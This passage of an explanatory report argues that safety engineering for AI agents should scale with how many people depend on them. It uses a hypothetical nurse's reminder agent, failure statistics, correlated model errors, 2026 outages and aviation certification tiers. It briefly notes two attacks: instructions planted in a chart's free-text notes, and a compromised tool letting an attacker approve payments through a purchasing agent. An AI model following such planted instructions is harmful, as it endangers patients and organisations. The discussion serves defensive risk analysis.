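# Matching the safety engineering of AI agents to the number of people who depend on them

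## AI agents, dependence and engineering rigor

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on other systems. For example, a chatbot can list train departures, while an agent can also buy the ticket. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and individuals use them to manage calendars and inboxes. Agents' work sometimes affects people who have never used them and may not know they exist.

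The damage from an AI agent's failure depends partly on how many people were relying on it. Engineers who design aircraft and buildings have long worked to stricter standards where a failure would endanger more people. AI companies have mostly based their safeguards on a model's capabilities. A rule based only on capability treats an agent the same whether it serves one person or a million.

### The model and the agent around it

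At the core of most current agents is a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text in reply to text. On its own it can only answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two layers of software that turn a model into an agent. The harness converts the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. The scaffold supplies particular tools and services, for instance a web browser, a database connection or a memory of earlier sessions. Together they create a loop in which the agent plans a step, carries it out, observes the outcome and plans again. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent. ("Plan" is shorthand here for output that would count as planning if a person produced it.)

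The same model can therefore be part of very different agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it may do) from its autonomy (how freely it can decide when and how to do it). If a developer replaces a tool that only reads patient records with one that can also alter them, the agent can do harm in new ways even though the model hasn't changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats a safe model as only part of a safe agent, since developers must also design the prompts, tools and environment with care.

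Agents have only recently become good enough to depend on. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes a May 2024 workshop where participants asked an agent to reserve a library book, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. By mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found commercial agents appearing in most industries, although companies still confined customer-facing agents to narrow, tightly guarded tasks.

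### A nurse's agent at three sizes

In a hypothetical case, a nurse builds an agent to remind her when each patient's medication is due. She writes its instructions in ordinary language and connects a commercial model to the ward's medication chart and to her phone. The agent reads the chart, works out which dose comes next and sends her a reminder. If she has not recorded the dose in the chart, it reminds her again. It cannot change the chart. Unlike an alarm set for fixed times, the agent adjusts when a doctor changes a prescription or a patient leaves for surgery.

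This software is modest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, would have excluded it, because the survey covered only public, general-purpose products that can change things on a computer. But the software has the loop, and it is useful enough that all 40 nurses on the ward adopt it, followed by 6,000 nurses across a hospital group. Each copy reads the patient list of the nurse who runs it, but the model, instructions and tools remain the same.

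Suppose the first nurse looks after six patients in a shift, her ward has 30 beds, and the hospital group has 150 such wards, or 4,500 beds in total.

Roles also change when an agent gains users. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer (who builds and runs a product on top of the model) and the user. The first nurse is both deployer and user. When the ward adopts her agent, she becomes the deployer for 39 colleagues, perhaps without thinking of herself as one. The model developer may not notice the change.

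### Users and dependents

A user is someone who interacts directly with an agent. A dependent is someone who would suffer harm or a serious setback if the agent failed or disappeared, whether or not they use it. The nurse is a user. Her patients never interact with the agent, but they are its dependents if she relies on it to give their medication on time.

Reach is the number of direct users, which is the measure most laws use. Dependency breadth, or breadth for short, is the number of dependents. The two can change at different rates. When the nurse's agent spreads to the whole ward, its reach grows 40-fold, but the number of patients grows only fivefold because nurses on different shifts look after the same beds.

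The number of people who use an agent can also be very different from the number who depend on it. Suppose two million people use an agent that suggests dinner recipes. If it vanished, nearly all of them would open a cookbook or another app. Only a few people with severe allergies, who trust it to screen ingredients, depend on it. An emergency dispatch agent might have three users, the operators on duty in a control room, but it decides which ambulance goes where, so everyone in the city who may need one depends on it. A regulator who counted only users would rank the recipe agent far above the dispatch agent.

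*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for grading the risk of an agent's individual actions, makes a similar distinction. Its scale score covers only the people, files or services an action directly affects, while its system dependency score covers how much other systems, processes and people rely on the component the agent acted on.

Some people who depend on an AI agent are hard to identify because they rely on it only through other software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that handles a company's purchasing. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and gains the power to modify contracts and approve payments. The staff and suppliers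 at the end of such a chain depend on an agent they have never used, so a list of its users would not include them.

Breadth is the number of people who depend on an agent. Dependency depth is how much each of them stands to lose if it fails, given the alternatives at hand. A late vitamin tablet matters little, while a late dose of insulin can do serious harm. A large part of depth is substitutability, which is how quickly and completely dependents can switch to something else. A nurse who still has the medication chart can go back to reading it within a minute, but a ward that stopped printing its medication sheets a year ago will need longer. A substitute also helps only once somebody notices the failure. If the agent's reminders stop altogether, the nurse will notice during her shift, but she may not notice if it skips one dose in 500.

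Copying an agent also creates a risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many copies or users of a system fail together. Reid and colleagues point out that the same flaw can recur in every instance of an agent, which has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index ran on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so agents from different companies may share flaws too.

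Engineers therefore distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person is harmed, from societal risk, the chance that one event harms many people. A patient's individual risk from the nurse's agent may be the same at all three sizes, but only the hospital group is large enough for one bad update to delay medication for thousands of patients on the same night.

### What rigor consists of

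Rigor is how much work people do to prevent, find and limit failures, and how independent that work is. Most of these methods predate AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to make the security of agents part of their existing practice, and much of their advice would be familiar to engineers in other fields.

Designers begin with hazard analysis, listing the ways a system could fail and the causes and consequences of each failure. For the nurse's agent, the list might include two patients with the same surname, a phone without signal, and a dose that a doctor has postponed by telephone but not yet on the chart. Threat modelling does the same for deliberate attacks. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through every step of a system. In this case, it would identify the chart's free-text notes as a risk, because anyone who can write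 a note could include an instruction that the model may follow.

Independent verification means that someone other than the builder checks the result. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and regular third-party reviews. Agents are hard to verify. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the model chooses each step as it goes, so the same agent may take different paths through the same task on different runs. One successful trial therefore proves little, and testers have to repeat trials under varied conditions. Few companies publish evidence that they do this. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of the 30 products they examined.

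Redundancy provides a second way to do the job when the first one fails. The government agencies recommend overlapping layers of security, failover to a backup, and designs that keep some functions running when others stop. On the ward, a printed medication sheet would work as a backup. A second copy of the agent would not help much, because both would use the same model and instructions and so share their flaws.

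Once the agent is in use, monitoring shows whether it still works. The agencies want operators to watch an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. A simple monitor for the nurse's agent would catch the one missed dose in 500 by comparing the reminders sent with the doses due and raising an alarm at any gap.

Change control sets rules for who may alter a system, what tests must come first and how to undo the change. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions to roll back to, and extending access and autonomy in stages. Change control is particularly difficult for the nurse, because the model's supplier can change how her agent behaves by replacing the model with a newer one, even if her instructions stay the same. In the agencies' scenario, the company reviewed the purchasing agent's permissions at launch but failed to review them again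 as other agents came to rely on it.

An incident response plan sets out what to do when these safeguards fail. Somebody must have the authority to switch the agent off at any hour, and 6,000 nurses must find out quickly that they should go back to the chart. The agencies advise organizations to rehearse these procedures. Reid and colleagues add that all controls depend on basic infrastructure, such as logs and reliable identities for each agent, without which nobody can reconstruct what went wrong.

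### Why rigor comes in tiers

All of this takes money and time. A formal hazard analysis, an outside reviewer and a team on call would cost far more than the agent saves one nurse. If they were required, she would give up the agent or, more probably, ignore the requirement. Reid and colleagues accept that an organization may tolerate more failures and apply fewer controls where the potential harm is minor, while high stakes warrant more and stronger ones. Human attention is also scarce, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

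Engineers deal with this by defining a small number of tiers, fixing the work that each tier requires, and assigning every system to one of them. The nuclear field calls this a graded approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System* (2014) matches the strictness of control to the risk that losing control would bring. The agency's 2022 glossary, which the Finnish research institute VTT quotes, specifies that both the likelihood and the possible consequences matter. The United States Department of Energy's *Graded Approach* also takes into account the size of the hazard, the facility's mission and the stage of its life cycle.

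NASA sorts its software into classes, and the class determines how much risk management, testing, documentation and verification a project needs. A project's manager must meet the stricter requirements if it moves up a class and may trim the process to save resources if it moves down. NASA has instructed its engineers to assign the higher class when software seems to fit two.

A graded scheme still needs a property that determines a system's tier. "Consequences" can mean the worst outcome for a single person, the number of people affected, or the importance of the function that stops. The same system can fall into different tiers depending on which meaning is used.

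### Capability, breadth or both

So far, the safeguards required of an AI system have usually depended on its capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, compares twelve company policies and finds that nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability above which extra safeguards apply. Google DeepMind (2025) added another kind of capability level to its policy in April 2026. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability and places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 operations. Wider use of the nurse's agent cannot push it past any of these thresholds, because wider use does not make it more capable.

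Guidance written specifically for agents covers more than capability, but it can still leave out how many people depend on an agent. In version 1.0 of its framework, from January 2026, IMDA listed five factors that affect how bad a failure would be: how much error the domain tolerates, whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can access external systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. The list, which IMDA described as non-exhaustive, did not include the number of people affected. A hospital manager working through the five factors could therefore give the same answers whether one nurse or 6,000 depended on the agent. IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

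*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) contains a proposal that does count reach, in a broad sense that includes downstream systems as well as users. It multiplies three quantities:

risk score = C × A × R

C is the compute used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector. A coordinating body would recalculate the score whenever reach changed. It would also set a minimum value of R for highly capable models, so that a powerful model in a sealed test environment would not score zero.

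For the nurse's agent, C and A stay fixed while R grows 6,000-fold, yet the score remains tiny. If R counted only users and the most widely deployed model had 600 million of them, the whole hospital group would have an R of 0.00001. The formula suits its purpose of tracking the damage that a misaligned frontier model could do across a sector, but 4,500 patients waiting for their medication would hardly affect the score.

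If breadth of use helped set an agent's tier directly, the agent could move to a higher tier without any change to its code. The first nurse could keep using hers with little more than common sense and the chart as a fallback, but the hospital group would have to show a hazard analysis, an independent test, a working backup and a plan for switching the agent off. Someone would first have to find out how far the agent had spread, and nobody in the nurse's story has had that job.

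## How the risk changes as more people depend on one agent

Suppose each nurse gives 50 doses a day and the agent misses one reminder in 10,000. The first nurse would see a miss about every 200 days, and might well forget one before the next came along. Her ward of 40 nurses needs 2,000 reminders a day, so it has 0.2 misses a day, or one every five days. The hospital group's 6,000 nurses need 300,000 reminders a day, and 30 of those never arrive. (These totals put every nurse on duty every day. A real roster would lower the ward's total and the group's in about the same proportion.)

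A patient who takes eight doses a day has about a one in 1,250 chance of a missed reminder that day at any of the three sizes. The expected number of failures, however, rises in step with use:

expected failures = N × p

Here N is the number of uses and p is the probability that any one use fails.

When the agent misses a reminder, the nurse can still catch the miss by checking the chart. If nurses catch 95% of the misses that way, the first nurse would miss a dose because of the agent about once in 4,000 working days, or 20 years. She could reasonably say that it has never caused her to miss a dose. Across the hospital group, the agent would cause three missed doses every two days.

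### The same average, with a different spread

Thirty misses a day is an average, and two agents with that average can be dangerous in quite different ways.

In the milder case the misses are scattered, and each reminder fails or arrives independently of the others. The daily count then follows a binomial distribution. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is

√(N·p·(1 − p)) = √(300,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 5.5

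On about 19 days in 20 the group would have between 19 and 41 misses, and its pharmacists could plan for that.

Now suppose that single reminders never fail, but that on one day in 10,000 a faulty update stops all 300,000. This is a common-cause failure. The average is still 30 a day, but the standard deviation becomes

300,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 3,000

Such a day comes about once in 27 years. If the group used the agent for a decade, there would be about a 70% chance of no failures, and the agent would then look safer than one that misses 30 reminders a day.

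Real systems fall between these extremes, and even slight dependence can greatly increase the spread of outcomes across a large group. If ρ is the correlation between any two reminders on the same day, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ]. With ρ at 0.001, close to independence, the group's standard deviation rises from 5.5 to 95. For the first nurse, with 50 reminders a day, the same correlation adds about 5% to the variance, too little to notice. A small trial can therefore miss a dependence that dominates the risk in a large deployment.

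Missed reminders do more harm when they happen all at once than when the same number are spread out, because help is limited. A total of 300,000 misses on one day every 27 years is equivalent to 30 a day. Suppose the group's pharmacists can trace and correct 500 missed reminders a day. They would correct all of the scattered misses, but on the day of the faulty update they would correct 500 and leave 299,500, which averages almost 30 a day over the 27 years. This is one reason some safety regulators set separate limits for accidents that harm many people at once.

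### How much rigor pays

Rigor lowers p, but it costs money. To see how much is worth buying, suppose that each improvement by a given factor costs the same, so that going from one failure in 100 to one in 1,000 costs as much as going on to one in 10,000. The cost of rigor is then c·ln(p₀/p), where p₀ is the failure rate without any extra work, ln is the natural logarithm and c sets the price. A tenfold improvement costs about 2.3c. If each failure does harm worth s, then

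total cost = c·ln(p₀/p) + N·s·p

As p falls, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to p is zero:

−c/p + N·s = 0, which gives p* = c/(N·s)

(The second derivative, c/p², is positive, so this is a minimum.) The tolerable failure rate p* is the rate below which further improvement costs more than the harm it prevents. It is proportional to 1/N, so an agent with ten times as many uses should fail a tenth as often per use.

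As an invented example, suppose the nurse's first version misses one reminder in 100, a miss does $10 of harm on average (most do none, a few do a great deal), and c is $20,000 a year. A nurse who works 200 days a year needs 10,000 reminders a year.

| Users | Reminders a year | Tolerable failure rate | Yearly cost of rigor | Cost per nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nurse | 10,000 | no improvement pays | $0 | $0 |
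| 40 nurses | 400,000 | 1 in 200 | $14,000 | $350 |
| 6,000 nurses | 60 million | 1 in 30,000 | $114,000 | $19 |

For the single nurse, the formula gives a tolerable failure rate of one in five. Her agent already fails less often than that, so she should leave it as it is. Halving its failures would cost her $14,000 a year and prevent $500 of harm. At the rate assumed earlier, one miss in 10,000, the agent is more reliable than the ward needs but fails three times as often as the hospital group can tolerate. The group spends more on safety engineering in total but far less per nurse, because one hazard analysis or test serves every copy of the agent.

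The rule requires only that an agent cause no more total harm on 150 wards than it did on one. At the optimum, N·p* equals c/s, which is 2,000 misses a year for both the single ward and the group.

The result depends on its assumptions, including that the cost of rigor stays the same as N grows. If every nurse needed separate training to reduce failures, that cost would grow with N too, and the tolerable failure rate would be the same at every size. The 1/N rule applies to work that people do once and then share.

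Improvement may also get harder as failures become rarer. If halving the failure rate p doubles the cost of rigor, so that the cost is k/p for some constant k, the tolerable rate becomes √(k/(N·s)). This rate falls inversely with the square root of use, so a hundredfold increase in reminders justifies only a tenfold improvement. Some failure rates may be unachievable at any price. The operator then has to make each failure less harmful, for instance with a printed backup, or limit how many people depend on the agent.

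The harm per failure, s, may not stay constant either. With only 500 corrections available a day, a miss does more harm on a bad day than on a good one. If s rises with the number of people who depend on the agent, N, the tolerable failure rate falls faster than 1/N.

The formula also assumes that whoever pays for the safety engineering also bears the harm from failures. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm would minimize its own costs by accepting a failure rate ten times too high. This is an argument for having someone outside the company set the requirement, and it gets stronger as more people depend on the agent because the harm to others grows.

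N is the number of uses, and s reflects how deeply people depend on the agent. The risk depends on the product of the two, so the dispatch agent can rank far above the recipe agent even if it is used less, and the formula doesn't support a rule based on user numbers alone. Capability is not a separate term, but it affects two of the others. A more capable model may start from a lower p₀, and it may also get tools that make each failure more harmful.

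### Showing that a failure is rare

A requirement of one failure in 30,000 is useful only if somebody can check it. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many trials that takes. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). That chance is 5% when n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. After about 3/p trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below p. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total.

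For one miss in 10,000, that means 30,000 reminders in a row without a miss. The first nurse would need 600 days to reach that number, the ward 15 days and the hospital group less than two and a half hours. A large user base tests the agent very quickly, but it does so on patients. If the true rate were one in 100, the group would have about 300 misses in those two and a half hours. The ward would probably see its first miss within a few hours, and the nurses could stop using the agent then.

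The count is also valid only for trials that resemble future use, failures that somebody notices, and software that stays the same. It restarts at zero when the supplier replaces the model.

Common-cause failures make this much worse. If a fault stops every reminder on the same day, each day counts as only one trial for the whole hospital group. Showing that such a fault occurs on fewer than one day in 10,000 would take 30,000 days without one, or 82 years, and adding more nurses wouldn't shorten that time.

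Aviation engineers recognized decades ago that testing can't confirm very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, failures would be about 10 billion hours apart on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. By the same arithmetic, a million copies in constant use would produce a failure in little more than a year. Engineers can therefore measure failure rates in a very popular agent that are too low to measure in a laboratory, but only after the failures have happened in real use.

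Repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the trend does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified.

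The nurse's agent would be easier to test. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible for a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even the aviation target would take only 1.3 years. A reminder agent handles few inputs, and its target of one in 30,000 needs only 90,000 trials without a failure, so a developer could run it on simulated charts. Someone would still have to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than the run, and the simulated charts would have to include the oddities of real ones.

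### Backups that share the agent's errors

When one program cannot be tested to the required level, engineers may combine several versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. For a program that runs once a second, Butler and Finelli put the chance of a system failure within an hour at about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

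It is a poor assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than chance would predict, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Although such experiments can reveal dependence between unreliable programs, they can't establish independence between very reliable ones, because joint failures may be too rare to observe in a century of testing.

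Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on another 14,042. When two of the 349 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. For the 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

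Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Kim and colleagues also cite a study by Goel and colleagues, which used a different measure of similarity and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

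This matters for any design in which one model checks another. Suppose the hospital group adds a second agent, built on a competing developer's model, and raises an alarm whenever the two disagree. If both give the same wrong answer about a dose, there is no alarm. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct.

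They also simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked them with a language model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate, since some applications are weak, but an applicant whom one model misjudged would have had less chance of being judged differently by another employer.

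The results have some limitations. A badly worded question can draw people and models alike to the same wrong option, and an error in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share a mistake. The main measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, but that is little reason to expect current models' errors to be less alike, because the more accurate models in the study made more similar errors.

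### Why harm can grow faster than use

So far, doubling the number of uses has doubled the expected number of failures. At least three effects can make harm grow faster than the number of uses, by raising the failure rate or the harm per failure as more people use the agent.

Fallbacks have limited capacity. If one nurse's agent stops, she can ask a colleague to check her list. But if the agents stop across the whole hospital group, all the nurses need help at once and the pharmacy's phone lines jam, which also delays people who never used the agent.

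Computer systems have the same weakness. Ten servers each running at 75% of capacity can absorb the loss of two, which raises the load on the other eight to 94%. If a third fails, the remaining seven have to run at 107%, so they fail too. A backup that works for one failed server, or for one ward, may therefore make things worse when many fail together.

Attackers also gain more from a widely used agent. Much of the work of an attack is finding a flaw, which takes about the same effort however many people use the agent. If an attack costs $50,000 to prepare and brings in $20 per victim, it is profitable only above 2,500 victims. An attacker seeking profit would then have reason to target an agent used by 6,000 nurses but not one used by a ward of 40, even if the software were identical. The failure rate therefore depends on the number of users, so an agent's record with a small group is a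 poor guide to how often it will fail with a large one.

*The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) describes flaws that researchers with AI tools found in software that runs most of the world's websites. In November, the US National Security Agency told organizations to patch the software immediately or go offline, and attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. Popular software also has a security advantage, because more people look for its flaws and its makers can spread the cost of security over more users. Whether popularity makes an agent more or less secure depends partly on whether its maker spends money on security.

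Loss of skill raises the risk more slowly. If one nurse on the ward uses the agent, 39 colleagues still work from the chart every day and can cover for her when the agent fails. Once all 40 use it, they get less practice with the chart, and new nurses may never learn to work from it, so fewer people can make up for the agent's failures. Suppose nurses once caught 95% of missed reminders and now catch 80%. Missed doses across the hospital group would rise from 1.5 a day to six, even though the agent is as reliable as before, and monitoring only the agent would not reveal the increase.

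### When a model disappears

An agent can also fail because its model becomes unavailable, possibly for non-technical reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

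No testing by a hospital could have prevented those 19 days. A second supplier helps much more here than it does against shared errors, because two models may make the same mistakes, but an order against one company leaves the other's model running. The replacement still needs testing. A ward that switched to it on 12 June would have completed its 30,000 trial reminders by 27 June if none had failed, but the first nurse would have collected far fewer by then.

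ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks from the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority acted against it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban to measure how much people had come to depend on the chatbot. They compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around the block.

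*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of more than 36,000 programmers by the same researchers, found more mixed results. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Evidence from the ban therefore doesn't support a single figure for the effect of losing a chatbot. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when most people still remembered how they had worked without it. And losing a day's output is far less serious for a programmer than missing insulin is for a patient.

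### The outages of November 2026

Two large outages on consecutive days in November 2026 show how overload spreads through systems that millions of people depend on. Neither system was an AI agent, so the outages are evidence about this mechanism but not about how often agents fail.

On 12 November, many customers lost access to Microsoft's email service and many of its other workplace products. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. It began with a defect in a July update to the gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and the service. The update had passed its tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft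 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

The final incident report from Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had shifted onto the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Normally, the servers could have handled all three at once. Three months of operation without failure had provided an enormous number of trials, but none under all three conditions.

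The safeguards then spread the failure. Microsoft Teams had a fault of its own and, as designed, had switched its traffic from one gateway system to the other. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft's preliminary report on what followed. When servers stopped responding, the network sent their users to healthy servers, which became more likely to hit the same defect as their load rose. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Gaps between regions should have contained the failure but did not, because of a separate problem. When engineers restarted servers, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. The engineers also couldn't fix the problem by undoing the latest change, because the faulty change was months old.

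A day later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, in the longest such stop since the attacks of September 2001. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the account that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress. Technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, had tried to install a router in October and failed. On 13 November they went ahead even though a flaw in a fiber-optic line was interfering with the setup. The router set off a flood of messages through a backup copper line, and radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude traffic. Controllers reported trouble on both their primary and backup lines.

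The contractor, L3Harris, attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, and pointed out that it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. If "thousands" means 3,000, then by the rule of three that record rules out only failure rates above one in 1,000, and a single failure was enough to ground the country's flights.

Other failures followed within days. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Users in the United States filed 6.4 million reports with the outage tracker Downdetector in one week, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). Downdetector's research chief nonetheless saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) also concluded that the outages were probably unconnected.

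The Microsoft outage also disrupted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant. An organization that relied on Copilot as a fallback for its email would have lost both at once.

AI's role as a cause is much less clear. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that banking executives and National Security Agency officials told lawmakers that rushed patches for flaws found by AI had contributed to some of the outages. Senator Mark Warner also blamed a rush to patch software. The explanation is plausible, since AI now finds flaws faster than people can safely repair them, but it doesn't fit every case. The FAA's contractors were replacing copper wire with fiber. Microsoft's July update was a fix for an earlier problem, but that doesn't show that AI had found the problem.

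There is less evidence that AI-run attacks caused the outages. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told lawmakers that these were separate failures from maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Goldstein observes that none of the affected organizations described its own outage as an attack. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News in late November that nobody had "fully explained anything" beyond the fact that patches had caused outages. A week later, Bedford gave Congress his detailed account of the FAA's failure.

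## Aircraft and buildings: rules that count the people exposed

A manufacturer can fit the same cockpit display in a two-seat trainer and a 19-seat commuter airplane. If a faulty display could cause a crash, the commuter airplane's software has to go through a more demanding development process, even if the code is identical. Building codes also set stricter requirements above certain occupancy limits. In much of the United States, a theater for 301 people must resist earthquake forces 25% greater than a theater for 300.

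### Small airplanes

Part 23 of the US aviation regulations covers airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum takeoff weight of 19,000 pounds or less. The current text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Certification of normal category airplanes*, sorts them into four certification levels by passenger seating. Level 1 is for airplanes that seat no more than one passenger, Level 2 two to six, Level 3 seven to nine, and Level 4 ten to 19.

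Before 2017 the divisions depended largely on weight and engine type. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains that weight had once been a good guide to an airplane's performance and complexity. Then manufacturers began building light airplanes that were fast and complex. The FAA tightened the rules for them, often by borrowing from the rules for airliners, and some of the stricter rules also applied to simple airplanes. At public meetings in 2010, participants asked the FAA to base its requirements on risk, which is typically low for simple airplanes because they carry few people.

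The numerical limits on failures come from an older scale in the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011). The agency wrote this guidance for the previous version of Part 23, which manufacturers may still use to show compliance. The scale has four classes, based mainly on engine type and weight. Heavier airplanes usually carry more people, but the classes don't exactly match the seating levels. A light airplane with one piston engine and five passenger seats is in Level 2 but typically in Class I, the lowest class.

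In Class I, any one catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a million flight hours on average (10⁻⁶ per hour). The limit tightens tenfold with each class, to less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹) for commuter airplanes in Class IV.

The FAA derived the Class I limit from accident records. In poor visibility, light single-engine airplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours. Failures of the airplane's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours. The agency assumed that an airplane has about ten possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

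10⁻⁴ × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁶

None of these steps is based on the number of people on board. Heavier airplanes have stricter limits because they already had fewer fatal accidents. A full commuter airplane carries about ten times as many people as a two-seater, but its limit is a thousand times stricter, far more than the 1/N rule would require. Any one such failure therefore poses less risk both to each passenger and to the group as a whole. A newer standard from ASTM, a standards body, does take seating into account by combining an airplane's technical design with its certification level.

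The number of people harmed also affects how the FAA rates the severity of a failure. A failure that could seriously injure or kill one passenger is "hazardous", while one that would kill several people is "catastrophic" and has a stricter limit. Minor failures, which cause passengers no more than discomfort, have the same limit of one in 1,000 hours in every class, so the size of the airplane affects the limit only for more serious failures.

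The FAA argues that stricter standards for the lower classes could make flying less safe. Pilots' decisions cause most accidents in small airplanes, often because the pilot has lost track of terrain or weather. Moving maps and terrain warnings help, but many owners could not afford them if their makers had to meet the commuter standard. According to the FAA, a study of a demonstration program in Alaska found that the four classes had reduced accident rates.

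### Software levels

Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody can test software enough to show that it fails at most once in a billion hours. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, instead sets objectives for the work that goes into the software, based on how serious a failure would be. Its five levels run from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The objectives include showing that the tests cover every requirement. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

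The FAA's guidance links the levels to the airplane classes. (It cites the previous edition of the standard, DO-178B. The objectives below are for the current one.) For a primary system whose failure would be catastrophic, the usual requirements are:

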